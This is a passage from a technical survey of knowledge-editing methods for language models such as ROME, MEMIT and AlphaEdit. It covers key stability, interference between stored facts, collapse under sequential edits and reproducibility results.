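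Youssef and colleagues could even recover the new answer from the edited matrix without a prompt. They placed 600 edited matrices in a model one after another, gave the model five meaningless tokens as input, and trained the other weights of the same layer so that the model produced the inserted answer. On matrices not used in training, this recovered the inserted answer 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. They attribute this mainly to the edits being too strong, which gives the new answer an unnaturally high probability.

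The whitening in ROME's formula also makes the edit larger. The correction (v* − Wk*)uᵀ has the size ‖v* − Wk*‖·‖u‖, and the shortest u with uᵀk* = 1 points along k*. Pointing u along C⁻¹k* instead protects the other keys but makes u longer. In the two-pair example, its length is 1.25 instead of 1. Whitening also leaves a recognizable direction in the update, since every row is a multiple of k*ᵀC⁻¹. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses this fact. An attacker who has the update and a good estimate of C can recover the direction of k* and compare it with the keys of candidate subjects to identify the edited one.

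Unedited matrices are less sensitive than edited ones to the loss of their largest terms. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 terms and had the model continue 100 passages from Wikipedia. Unedited GPT-J produced 1.37 different continuations per passage on average, against 2.46 after an edit. For Llama 3 the figures were 1.36 and 1.84. So a pair that ROME writes stands out from what the matrix learned in training. We would expect this whether training stored facts as many small, overlapping pairs or did not store them as pairs at all.

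The old fact can also return without any further change to the weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* tests edited models on prompts that begin by mentioning the old answer. After ROME edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reverted to the old answer in 55% of cases when the prompt began with a Wikipedia summary of that answer, 62% when it began by repeating the answer, and 38% when it began with a question containing the answer. The failure rate across all edits would be lower, because the researchers kept only cases that had already shown the problem.

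After the edit, the new answer still ranked ahead of the old one in the early layers at the subject's last token. The old answer entered later, at the end of the prompt, through particular attention heads. The edit had therefore changed the MLP's contribution as intended but left another route to the old fact. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that some heads encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. But the heads may have been partly copying the old answer from the prompt, since every one of these prompts contains it.

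### Recall in one direction

Edits fail most clearly on reversed questions. Niu and colleagues edited models to give Rome as the capital of Canada, for example, and tested whether they would then complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". On two sets of such edits, GPT-2 XL did so in 23.7% and 25.2% of cases, and Llama 2 in 33.4% and 33.6%. Meng and colleagues had already reported that edits work in only one direction.

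Anyone who learns that Rome is the capital of Canada can answer both questions, so the failure is a good reason not to say that the edit gave the model this knowledge. It is no objection to the linear-memory model, which predicts it. Take the correlation matrix from the two-pair example, with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). It stores the value (0, 1) for the key (0.6, 0.8). To get from the value back to the key, one has to multiply by the transposed matrix, whose rows are the columns of the original:

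Wᵀv₂ = (0.6, 0.8) = k₂

In general, Wᵀ recalls keys from values as accurately as W recalls values from keys, if the values are orthogonal and of length 1. But a transformer multiplies by Wᵀ only when it calculates gradients during training, never when it computes an answer. Even if it computed Wᵀv, the result would be a vector of hidden activations inside the MLP, which later layers cannot read. When the prompt starts with "Rome", the MLP computes the activation vector for "Rome" and multiplies it by W as usual. If f is close to zero for that vector, the output is what it was before the edit.

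The fair baseline for Niu and colleagues' reversed scores is therefore the unedited model's score, not 100%. If facts are stored in only one direction, the edit should leave the reversed score about where it was.

Some associative memories work in both directions. In Kohonen's autoassociative memory, a subject and its attribute could be two halves of a single pattern, and either half could retrieve the whole. The one-way edits don't show that trained MLPs lack such memories, because ROME's method always writes a one-way pair. To learn how training stores facts, an experimenter would have to test recall in both directions on unedited facts. The reversed question would also need its own control, since the training text may have stated the fact both ways.

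### Experiments that could separate the two claims

A successful edit shows that W can be rewritten, but not that W stores facts as key-value pairs. Testing that claim requires experiments whose outcome depends on what W learned in training.

| Experiment | Expected if W stores the fact as a pair | Expected if W is merely rewritable | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit layers where tracing finds little | Edits work worse there | Edits work about equally well | Hase and colleagues: about equally well |
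| Compare the best possible edits at chosen and random places | Chosen places win | No consistent winner | Wang and Veitch: no clear winner for truthfulness in attention heads; not tested for facts in MLPs |
| Edit something the model is unlikely to store for each subject | The edit fails | The edit works | Niu and colleagues: it worked for verb agreement |
| Replace W with a random matrix of similar size, then edit | Paraphrase and neighbour scores fall sharply | Scores hold up, apart from the damage done by the random matrix | Not run in the studies above |
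| Give the subject a neutral value | The model forgets this subject's facts and few others | The model still answers correctly | Not run in this form in the studies above |

The first three experiments mainly test whether a successful edit is evidence of storage, and their results suggest that it is weak evidence. They can't rule out that W holds pairs, since a memory that already holds many facts would also accept new ones.

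Replacing the subject's value with a neutral one would be a more direct test. The experimenter would use ROME's formula, but set v* to the average MLP output over many subjects instead of a vector optimized to produce a particular answer. If the model then failed to give the Space Needle's location and designer, while its answers about other towers stayed the same, W must have supplied those facts through the Space Needle's key. The erasure experiment of Hase and colleagues was similar, but they optimized their edits to make the true answer improbable, which may suppress the answer in the later layers without removing the information.

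Writing a neutral value into one layer would probably change little, because restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect in causal tracing. The test would have to cover a block of neighbouring layers, with the key recomputed in each. It should also include an equally large change along the key of a different subject. Otherwise, the model might stop naming Seattle only because the edit damaged it.

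## Does each subject have a stable key?

A ROME edit to a fact about the Space Needle carries over to new texts only if the fraction f(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k* stays high at the last token of the tower's name, whatever words come before it and whichever name the writer uses.

If every prompt starts with the subject, the subject's activation vector k is always the same. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) describes the drawback that two new facts about one subject then share a key, and no matrix can return two different values for the same key. If some prompts put other text before the subject, the key's stability has to be measured.

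### How similar is similar enough?

*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives how large the overlap between two keys of the same subject has to be. A language model computes a score for each possible next word, then converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose the old answer's score is ε₁ higher than the new one's before the edit, and we want the new answer's score to be ε₂ higher afterwards. The edit then has to shift the difference between the two scores by ε₁ + ε₂. An ε₂ of about 2.3 gives the new answer a probability of about 90% if no third answer competes.

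To get a formula, Yan and colleagues assume that a single attention layer connects the edited layer to the output. The shift for another key k_s of the same subject is proportional to its overlap with k*, so a successful edit requires

k_sᵀC⁻¹k* ≥ (ε₁ + ε₂) / (‖(w_new − w_old)ᵀW_V‖ ‖v*‖)

w_new and w_old are the vectors that turn the final hidden state into the scores of the two answers, and W_V is the matrix that attention applies to whatever it copies. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because v* may point in a direction that does little for the new answer.

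A longer v* lowers the required overlap. Suppose the old answer leads by 3 and the new one should lead by 2.3. If the edit shifts the score difference by 5.3 at k*, f has to be 1, but if it shifts the difference by 10.6, an f of one half is enough. Yan and colleagues found that the values in Llama 2 (7B) were much longer after ROME edits than before. But a longer v* also affects other subjects more. Yan and colleagues derive an upper limit for the overlap with those subjects' keys, and this limit falls by the same factor as the required overlap, so a longer v* doesn't make the two requirements easier to satisfy together.

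### Measured keys

Yan and colleagues measured key overlaps in layer 5 of Llama 2 for 100 CounterFact facts. They divided each overlap by that of the original key with itself, so their measure is in effect f. When they put 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt, f fell from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.9. When they replaced the subject with other names for it, generated by GPT-4o-mini, f was generally below 0.4 and sometimes no higher than for random keys. Shuffling the tokens of the name had a similar effect, but a shuffled name no longer refers to the subject, so a low f there shows only that the key depends on token order.

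Keys look much more stable under ordinary cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) compared the keys that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produces for the same fact phrased as a statement, a question and an instruction. The similarities between these keys averaged 0.88 to 0.92, compared with about 0.04 between keys for two different subjects.

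The two findings are compatible, because f weights the directions differently. Suppose C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so that activations vary a lot along the first coordinate and little along the second. The keys k* = (10, 1) and k = (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. But C⁻¹ divides the first coordinate by 100, so k*ᵀC⁻¹k = 1 − 1 = 0. So f is zero, and an edit made for k* would have no effect at k.

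Whitening can therefore turn a small difference between two phrasings into a large one if enough of the difference lies along directions that ordinary text rarely uses. Liu and colleagues found that changing the phrasing moved the edit's contribution to the MLP output by an average distance of 26.1 with C in the formula and 17.4 with the identity matrix in its place. They report a similar pattern for Llama 3.1 (8B).

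They then estimated how much movement an edited model tolerates by adding random noise to v* and checking whether the model still gave the new answer at least 90% of the time. After single-fact edits, it tolerated noise of length up to 92.9. When one v* encoded several facts about the same subject, the limit was only 23.3, below the measured movement of 26.1. This suggests that changing a statement to a question rarely spoils a single edit but can spoil a combined one. Random noise may be too mild a test, however, because rephrasing moves the output in a systematic direction.

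### Renamed subjects

Yan and colleagues also counted how often the new answer was the model's most probable one after each kind of change. One of their edits, which moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica, can fail when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia". Their remedy, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), is a small trained module that adjusts the activation vector before it reaches W. A gate turns the adjustment on or off for each token. One term of the training objective increases the whitened overlap between k* and the keys of the subject's other names and contexts, and a second keeps k* itself from moving.

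The table gives percentages for CounterFact, averaged over three runs. The altered prompts are ones that REP did not see in training.

| Model | Method | Original prompt | Other name | Shuffled name | Long context | Related facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | ROME | 100.0 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 89.8 | 96.1 |
| | with REP | 100.0 | 75.5 | 28.7 | 91.3 | 94.6 |
| Mistral (7B) | ROME | 99.9 | 71.8 | 14.3 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
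| | with REP | 99.8 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2 (7B) | ROME | 99.6 | 62.7 | 18.1 | 93.9 | 95.6 |
| | with REP | 99.4 | 75.6 | 65.4 | 95.8 | 91.0 |

Long context did little harm to the edits even though it reduced f considerably, and over 60% of edits worked when the subject was called by another name, although f was mostly below 0.4. Edits evidently still work at a fraction of their full strength, so the success rate is a lenient test of whether a subject has one key.

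REP raised the success rate for other names by about 13 points in all three models. Yan and colleagues' headline gain of 66.4 points was measured with EMMET, a related editing method, on shuffled names that the module had seen in training. On new shuffles the gain was 26.0 points. REP also sometimes damages related facts more than the table shows. With EMMET on Qwen2, the share left intact fell from 92.5% to 76.4%.

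The gains support the idea that mismatched keys cause many of the failures, because REP is trained only on keys, not on the new answer. They are weaker support for the linear-memory model, since the improved recall comes partly from the gate and the module, which the original MLP doesn't have.

A network may still represent two names as the same subject in some other way. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the hidden states of five models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. It checked whether the states at the last token of each name formed a separate cluster for each person, place or organization. In Llama 2 (7B), the states for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state overlap at the input but are clearly separate by layer 8. Clusters were less clean when a subject's names looked very different. The basketball team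 Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, scored 0.5 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation.

Sakata and colleagues first reduced the states to 20 dimensions, chosen to separate the subjects. Their result therefore shows that a small part of the hidden state contains the information, but a memory multiplies W by the whole activation vector. They also used hidden states rather than the MLP activations that serve as keys.

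Unlike CounterFact, the benchmark *UniEdit* (2025) has a separate test for renamed subjects, in which an alias replaces the original name in the edited question.

### Two keys in one formula

Unstable keys also explain a fault that for some time made ROME look worse than its mathematics. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, investigated edits after which a model lost its abilities at once and, typically, repeated a single word. They found no reason for this in ROME's objective, but they did find one in its code. The formula uses the averaged key k* throughout. The code used k* in the factor C⁻¹k* but the key of the single original prompt, k°, in the other places:

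Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk°)

When both keys are k*, the denominator is k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, which is positive for every nonzero k*. With two different keys, the denominator can be close to zero or negative, and the numerator need not shrink with it. The output at k* then changes by (v* − Wk°)/f(k°), so the less stable the subject's key is between the two contexts, the larger the update.

In the earlier two-pair memory, let k* = (1, 0), for which C⁻¹k* = (1, −0.75), and let the new value be (1, 1). Suppose the single prompt produces k° = (0.62, 0.78). The denominator is then 0.62 − 0.585 = 0.035 instead of 1. The edited matrix returns exactly (1, 1) for k°, so a test on the original prompt would pass. But the matrix returns about (28.6, 0.7) for k*. The edit also moves the output for the unrelated query (0, 1) by (−20.7, −0.5), while the correct formula would move it by (0, −0.75).

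Gupta and colleagues corrected the code in two ways, one using k* everywhere and the other k°. Both versions produced far smaller updates for the problem cases. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the original code scored 62.4 on efficacy, and the version with k* scored 97.9. The correction made less difference on average for single edits. In GPT-J, the corrected version scored 99.1 on paraphrases and 80.6 on neighbours, close to what Meng and colleagues reported in 2022.

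Averaging the key over prefixes, rather than using the key from the single prompt, raised the paraphrase score from 88.7 to 95.8 in GPT-2 XL and from 97.0 to 99.1 in GPT-J. A subject's key in one context is therefore a fair approximation of its key in others, but an average is better.

### Names at the start of a text

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) independently reports the same fault and examines which subjects trigger it. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the edits that ruined the model and 9.60 for ordinary ones. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, was 69 before editing and 26,085 after the worst edit. Using k* throughout kept perplexity below 71.

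In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all of these subjects were single-token names at the start of the prompt. A first token has no text before it, and its activations differ sharply from those of the same word later in a text. Activations also vary little between first tokens. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, their average distance from their common centre was 0.58, compared with 13.9 for tokens in later positions. So the same short name can have two very different keys, and the key it has at the start of a prompt is nearly the same for all names.

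Using k* everywhere kept the model from collapsing, but most of these edits still failed. The test prompts also began with the subject, so the network computed the first-token key, and the new answer appeared in only 5.2% of the GPT-2 XL cases. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the prompts, the new answer appeared in 100% of cases, but for only 16.9% of the paraphrases.

Newer models such as Llama 3 and Mistral avoid the problem because their tokenizers insert a marker before the text, so a subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, ROME edits ruined these models too.

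### Subjects whose last token does not decide

For some names, such as "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows Media Player", the first word matters more than the last token, where the linear-memory model places the key. In "Windows Media Player", attention at "Media" also seems to carry some of the information onward. Meng and colleagues contrast "Windows Media Player" with "NTFS", another Microsoft product, where the last letter is decisive even though the name spans several tokens. When the model recalls where Madame de Montesson died, the title "Madame" seems to matter most. In at least one of their traces, restoring the state at the subject's last token lowers the probability of the correct answer, while restoring it at an earlier token strongly raises that probability.

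In these cases, the model may store the location under the key for "Mitsubishi" and apply it to any company whose name starts that way. Or it may be guessing from a cue, since a French title makes a French place of death likely. Under either explanation, W does not hold a separate key-value pair for the full name at its last token.

### A picture of keys and values

Researchers can examine keys and values more directly in a small model trained on artificial facts. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) trains a two-layer transformer on walks through a graph of 2,048 entities. The graph has three circles, each containing all the entities in a different random order. Each of the 24 relations moves one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise around one of the circles. For example, the entity two steps clockwise from number 1234 on the second circle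 is number 2007.

In an appendix, Nishi and colleagues plotted the inputs (keys) and outputs (values) of the first layer's MLP for many prompts, using principal component analysis to project them onto the directions in which they vary most. Facts with the same answer on the same circle had similar keys and values, and a fact with a different answer was clearly separate in both plots. Nishi and colleagues call the check qualitative and conclude that the key-value view is compatible with their setup.

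The match between the two plots is compatible with the linear-memory model but does not establish it. An MLP gives similar outputs for similar inputs whatever its weights are, so the match would also appear in a network that stores nothing. The keys in the plots are the MLP's inputs, not the hidden activations that W multiplies. They also group by answer, whereas under the linear-memory model they should group by subject. If prompts about different entities already share a key because they share an answer, part of the lookup happened before W.

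The projection also hides the differences that matter most for an edit, because principal component analysis keeps the directions of greatest variance, while C⁻¹ gives the most weight to the directions of least variance. In the example with the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1), a plot of the first component alone would put both at the same point, although f between them is zero. Yan and colleagues' plot for Slovenia, which has the same limitation, shows that long context moves the key only slightly, and that some of the country's other names land close to the original while others land far away. The distant names have clearly different keys, but the nearby ones could still have a low f.

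## How much do stored pairs interfere with one another?

A ROME edit about the Space Needle carries over to new sentences about it through the whitened overlap between keys. The same overlap also carries the edit to other subjects, where the change is damage. In a least-squares memory, the total damage from one edit depends only on the size of the change and how much the edited key has in common with the others.

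### The side effect of one edit

Write h_ij = k_iᵀC⁻¹k_j for the whitened overlap between the keys of pairs i and j. Let r be the residual, the difference between the new value for pair i and the matrix's current output for k_i. The edit shifts the output for key j by

r · h_ij / h_ii

The fraction is f(k_j), with k_i as the edited key. To find the total damage we need the sum of h_ij² over all stored keys, and this sum simplifies because the products kⱼkⱼᵀ add up to C:

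Σⱼ h_ij² = k_iᵀC⁻¹ (Σⱼ kⱼkⱼᵀ) C⁻¹k_i = k_iᵀC⁻¹k_i = h_ii

Leaving out the edited pair's own term, h_ii², and dividing by h_ii² gives the sum of the squared shifts over all the other keys:

‖r‖² (1 − h_ii) / h_ii

Statisticians call h_ii the leverage of key i. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all N keys add up to D if C has an inverse. For the three keys in a plane from earlier, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), the leverages are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.68, which add up to 2. Changing the first key's output by r = (−1, 1) therefore changes the other two outputs by a total squared error of 2 × 0.18/0.82 = 0.44, as before. The same edit to the second key would disturb the other outputs most, because that key lies between the other two.

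If the keys are linearly independent, every leverage is 1 and an edit disturbs no other stored pair. With more keys than dimensions, some damage is unavoidable. Suppose a matrix with D = 6,400, as in GPT-2 XL, stores 64,000 pairs with equal leverages, so that each h_ii is 0.1. The squared shifts at the other 63,999 keys then add up to 9‖r‖², so a typical shift is about 1.2% of ‖r‖.

Storing more pairs barely changes this figure. With equal leverages, the mean squared shift is close to ‖r‖²(1/D − 1/N), so the typical shift approaches ‖r‖/√D as N grows. For GPT-2 XL, it never exceeds 1.25% of ‖r‖, whether the matrix holds a hundred thousand pairs or a hundred million.

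The damage can be much less even than the average suggests. If nine other keys were identical to the edited one and the rest did not overlap with it, the total would still be 9‖r‖², but the edit would shift nine outputs by the whole of r and leave the rest unchanged. Real keys fall somewhere between this case and an even spread, and the outputs for the keys most similar to the edited one shift the most.

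### A sequence of edits

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what happens when an editor applies ROME's formula again and again with the same C. After n edits the matrix is

W_n = W₀ + Σᵢ rᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ / h_ii

where rᵢ is the residual at step i, measured against the matrix as the earlier edits left it. The output for an original fact with key k_j has then moved by

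Σᵢ (h_ij / h_ii) rᵢ

For a fact inserted at step j, the sum includes only later edits. The earliest edits therefore have the most interference, and the matrix recalls the most recent one exactly.

This account is exact for edits to a single layer, because the network computes the keys before it multiplies by W. Editing several layers also changes the inputs to the higher ones, so their keys change and a C estimated from the original model is no longer accurate.

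Hu and colleagues conclude that the interference accumulates linearly and eventually makes the model fail. How fast it grows depends on the signs of the overlaps and the directions of the residuals. Each edit typically shifts an unrelated output by ‖r‖/√D. If all the shifts pointed the same way, about √D edits (80 for GPT-2 XL) would move the output by the full length of a residual. If the directions were independent, most of the shifts would cancel and it would take about D edits (6,400).

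The overlaps that Hu and colleagues measured average about zero, which suggests that much of the interference cancels. But they also report that ROME and MEMIT, a related method, make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits, which is closer to the fast estimate. In their own test, they applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J, and the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it had forgotten them.

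### Measured overlaps between subjects

Hu and colleagues measured how much real keys overlap, using 128 CounterFact facts that all their models complete correctly. They computed h_ij/h_ii for every pair of subjects from activations at the subject's last token, in eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Every layer of every model had nonzero overlaps, most of them close to zero and a few very large.

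Larger models had fewer large overlaps. Each model has 16,256 ordered pairs of different facts, and Hu and colleagues list the 20 largest overlaps in layer 0 for four models:

| Model | Largest overlap | 14th largest | 20th largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the large overlaps to closely related facts. For example, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky are both native Russian speakers, and their overlap in GPT-J is 1.00. Hu and colleagues infer that editing one man's native language to French in this layer would also change the other's to French.

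The spelling of the names is a simpler explanation. Two of GPT-J's 14 overlaps of 1.00 compare the University of Washington with itself, because two of the facts are about it. The other twelve come from six pairs of names with the same ending, such as Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, or Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1. These names probably share their last token. GPT-J computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP in layer 0 receives only the token's own vector and produces the same key whenever the token is the same. In GPT-2, attention comes first and mixes in some of the preceding text, which would explain why its overlaps for the same names are slightly below 1. The tables therefore show little about the middle layers, where ROME's edits work best.

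Hu and colleagues summarize the overlaps in each layer by their kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. Kurtosis tends to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, and is higher in early layers than in late ones. They take high kurtosis as a sign that a model stores facts more separately. But kurtosis measures how unevenly the interference is distributed, not how much there is, since multiplying every overlap by ten would leave it unchanged.

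They also found that the whitened keys in the last layer of Llama 3 (8B) are mostly at angles near 90° to each other, whereas the raw activations show no such pattern. In their view, the model tends to store different facts in orthogonal directions. Whitening alone produces at least part of this effect, because any set of linearly independent keys becomes exactly orthogonal when whitened with its own covariance, whatever network the keys came from.

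### Correlated keys in a controlled test

Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *TANSAR*, varied the similarity of the keys directly. Their memory is a correlation matrix outside the language model, so nothing corrects for overlap between keys as C⁻¹ does in ROME. The tests described here used artificial keys. Each correlated key combined a direction common to all keys, one of 64 topic directions and a random remainder.

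With 1,024 pairs stored in 1,024 dimensions and values of length 1, the mean squared length of the crosstalk was 1.00 for unrelated keys and 4.20 for correlated ones. Subtracting the average key from every key reduced the figure for correlated keys to 2.57. The stored value closest to the output was still the right one at least 98% of the time, even with four times as many pairs as dimensions.

Deleting a pair from such a memory means subtracting its outer product. This shifts the output for every other key by the deleted value times the inner product of the two keys. Abdulla and colleagues made 50 deletions for each type of key and measured the change relative to the length of the output:

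| Keys | Median change | Average change for the most similar key |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| Correlated | 1.8% | 16.1% |
| Correlated, average subtracted | 1.2% | 18.4% |

No deletion changed which stored value was closest to the output for any remaining key. Subtracting the average reduced the median damage but not the damage to the most similar key, so a low median is poor evidence that an edit spares the facts most like the edited one. Because the keys were artificial, these results check the algebra but don't measure interference in a language model.

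### Writing many facts at once

An editor with a thousand facts to change can solve for all of them together. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), which Meng and several co-authors published after ROME in 2022, does this by replacing ROME's exact constraint with a penalty. Let K_E and V_E hold the keys and new values of the facts to edit, and K the keys to protect. MEMIT looks for the change Δ that minimizes

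λ‖ΔK‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K_E − V_E‖²

The first term is the disturbance to the old outputs, the second is the error on the new facts, and λ sets the balance between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = R K_Eᵀ (λC + K_E K_Eᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V_E − WK_E holds the residuals. For a single fact, this is ROME's edit multiplied by h/(λ + h), where h is the whitened overlap of the edited key with itself. If h is 0.1, setting λ to 0.01 achieves 91% of the requested change, and setting it to 0.1 achieves half. The side effects shrink by the same factor, so for one fact the penalty only makes the edit weaker.

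*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) sets out the objectives of ROME and MEMIT side by side. Both contain the same term for preserving old outputs, and they differ only in whether the new facts enter as an exact requirement or as a penalty. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) calls this shared goal the preservation-memorization objective and adds the missing combination, an algorithm named EMMET that writes a whole batch exactly. Its solution has the form

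Δ = R (K_Eᵀ C⁻¹ K_E)⁻¹ K_Eᵀ C⁻¹

The matrix in brackets contains the whitened overlaps between the edited keys. Inverting it removes the crosstalk within the batch, much as the least-squares memory does for all its pairs. A sequence of ROME edits with a fixed C has no such correction, so each new edit disturbs the earlier ones. The inverse exists only if the edited keys are linearly independent, so a batch can't assign two new values to the same key. MEMIT's penalty allows such conflicting edits and produces a compromise between the two values.

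*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* found that EMMET and MEMIT perform similarly and degrade the model in similar ways. Replacing exact recall with approximate recall is therefore not enough to prevent the damage. Improvements are more likely to come from protecting the old outputs better, since all three methods use the same term to preserve them.

MEMIT also divides each change among several layers. Suppose five layers each supply a fifth of r, with similar overlaps in each. An unrelated key then receives five small shifts instead of one large one. These add up to the original shift if they point in the same direction, but their sum is less than half as long if they are independent. Spreading the change across layers also fits the causal tracing results better than ROME's single-layer edit does.

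### Gradual and sudden forgetting

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes two phases in models that receive one edit after another. At first the model slowly loses facts from earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly loses all coherence and can no longer recall edited facts or accept new edits.

Each edit adds a small shift to every output of the edited matrix, which explains the slow phase but not an abrupt collapse. One cause of collapse was a coding error in the original ROME, which could ruin a model with a single edit. The layers above the edited matrix may also tolerate shifted inputs up to some point and then fail, because they aren't linear.

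Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, compared several editing methods after 2,000 edits, applied in batches of 100. The table shows results for ROME, MEMIT and their own method, AlphaEdit. The first three score columns use CounterFact's comparisons between two answers, and the last is accuracy on zsRE.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
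| Llama 3 (8B) | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 37.0 |
| | ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 2.0 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 34.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 94.5 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 | 26.3 |
| | ROME | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 94.9 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 99.8 |

A model that assigns probabilities at random gets about half of the CounterFact comparisons right, so ROME's efficacy of 64.4 on Llama 3 doesn't mean that nearly two thirds of the edits survived. The zsRE score is a better measure of the model's state, and it fell from 37% before editing to 2% after.

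The number of edits a model can tolerate depends on the model. MEMIT, for example, still worked well on GPT-J after as many edits as had made it fail on Llama 3. ROME's scores may also be lower than its formula can achieve, since Gupta and colleagues' corrected code performed far better than the original over thousands of edits to GPT-J.

### AlphaEdit and the null space

MEMIT trades the new facts against the old outputs. AlphaEdit is an attempt to avoid the trade by making only changes that have no effect on the old keys. It has four steps:

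1. Run ordinary text through the model, form C and compute its eigenvectors. These are D orthogonal directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the activations vary along it.
2. Keep only the eigenvectors with an eigenvalue below 0.01. The matrix P projects a vector onto the space they span.
3. Choose a change of the form ΔP that minimizes the error on the new facts, plus the size of the change, plus its effect on the keys of facts edited earlier.
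4. Add ΔP to W.

If the kept eigenvalues were exactly zero, PK would be zero for every protected key, and so would the shift ΔPK in their outputs. The directions with zero eigenvalues make up the null space, which doesn't depend on the new facts, so P has to be computed only once per layer.

For a single fact with no earlier edits to protect, the third step changes the output for k* by a fraction a/(1 + a) of the requested residual, where a = ‖Pk*‖² is the squared length of the part of the key inside the null space. If a is 9, the edit makes 90% of the requested change, and if a is 1, it makes half. If k* lies entirely in directions that ordinary text uses, a is zero and the edit does nothing. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies this as a drawback of the projection, which weakens edits whose keys share a large component with the directions that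 other keys use most.

AlphaEdit needs an approximate null space to work. A sample of 100,000 activation vectors can span all D dimensions, in which case the exact null space would contain only the zero vector. And if the Space Needle's own key were among the protected activations, an exact projection would remove it completely, so no edit could change the matrix's output for it. AlphaEdit can rewrite such a fact only because its cutoff of 0.01 treats directions in which activations have only small components as unused. But activations from ordinary text also have small components in these directions, so the edit changes their outputs too.

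Edits also use up the M directions that P keeps, because at most M edited keys can be linearly independent after the projection. After M edits with independent keys, a new fact can be stored only by disturbing older edits or with an error of its own.

### How well the protection holds

AlphaEdit did much better than ROME and MEMIT on Llama 3, but it still disturbed other facts. Its neighbourhood score fell by about 22 points on Llama 3 and 8 points on GPT-J. This is consistent with the mathematics, since the method protects only the sampled activations, and only to the extent that the null space is exact.

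Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code and obtained nearly the same scores for efficacy, paraphrases and neighbours on Llama 3, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. They could not reproduce the consistency score, which compares the model's free text with reference text that fits the new fact. On Llama 3, Fang and colleagues had reported a rise from 24.1 to 32.4, but Suresh and Hariharan measured 3.6 before editing and 3.4 after. They treat the discrepancy as unresolved, so it is uncertain whether the edits improve longer passages as they do single answers.

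They then added edits in steps of 1,000, up to 10,000. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the largest number in the original study, and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made models worse at general question answering and changed which requests they refused. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer models, which Suresh and Hariharan attribute to differences in architecture. On the smallest model, Llama 3.2 (1B), 2,000 edits lowered the neighbourhood score from 85.1 to 60.0.

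A decline after 5,000 edits could occur because the edits had filled a null space of a few thousand dimensions, or because a small leak into the protected outputs had accumulated over thousands of edits. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured this leak on Llama 3 (8B) over 2,000 edits. For AlphaEdit and a variant of it, the change in the protected outputs grew steadily and was often larger than for MEMIT, which uses no projection. *BetaEdit* attributes this to the null space being only approximate.

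This is puzzling, because AlphaEdit scored far better than MEMIT on the same model after the same number of edits. Either a shift in the protected outputs is a poor measure of the damage that matters, or something other than the projection explains AlphaEdit's success. AlphaEdit also penalizes large changes, and that penalty alone could keep the model stable. *FisherEdit* (2026) treats the question as open and uses ablations to separate the effects of the projection, the penalty and the eigenvalue cutoff.

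Liu and colleagues, whose measurements linked whitening to sensitivity to phrasing, have a more basic objection to projecting onto the null space. Like whitening, the projection relies on directions that text rarely uses and ignores all others. They therefore regard it as the same mistake, and suspect that repeated edits of this kind gradually make a model less able to absorb new ones. If they are right, protecting other subjects conflicts with generalizing to new wordings, and a better null space would not change that.

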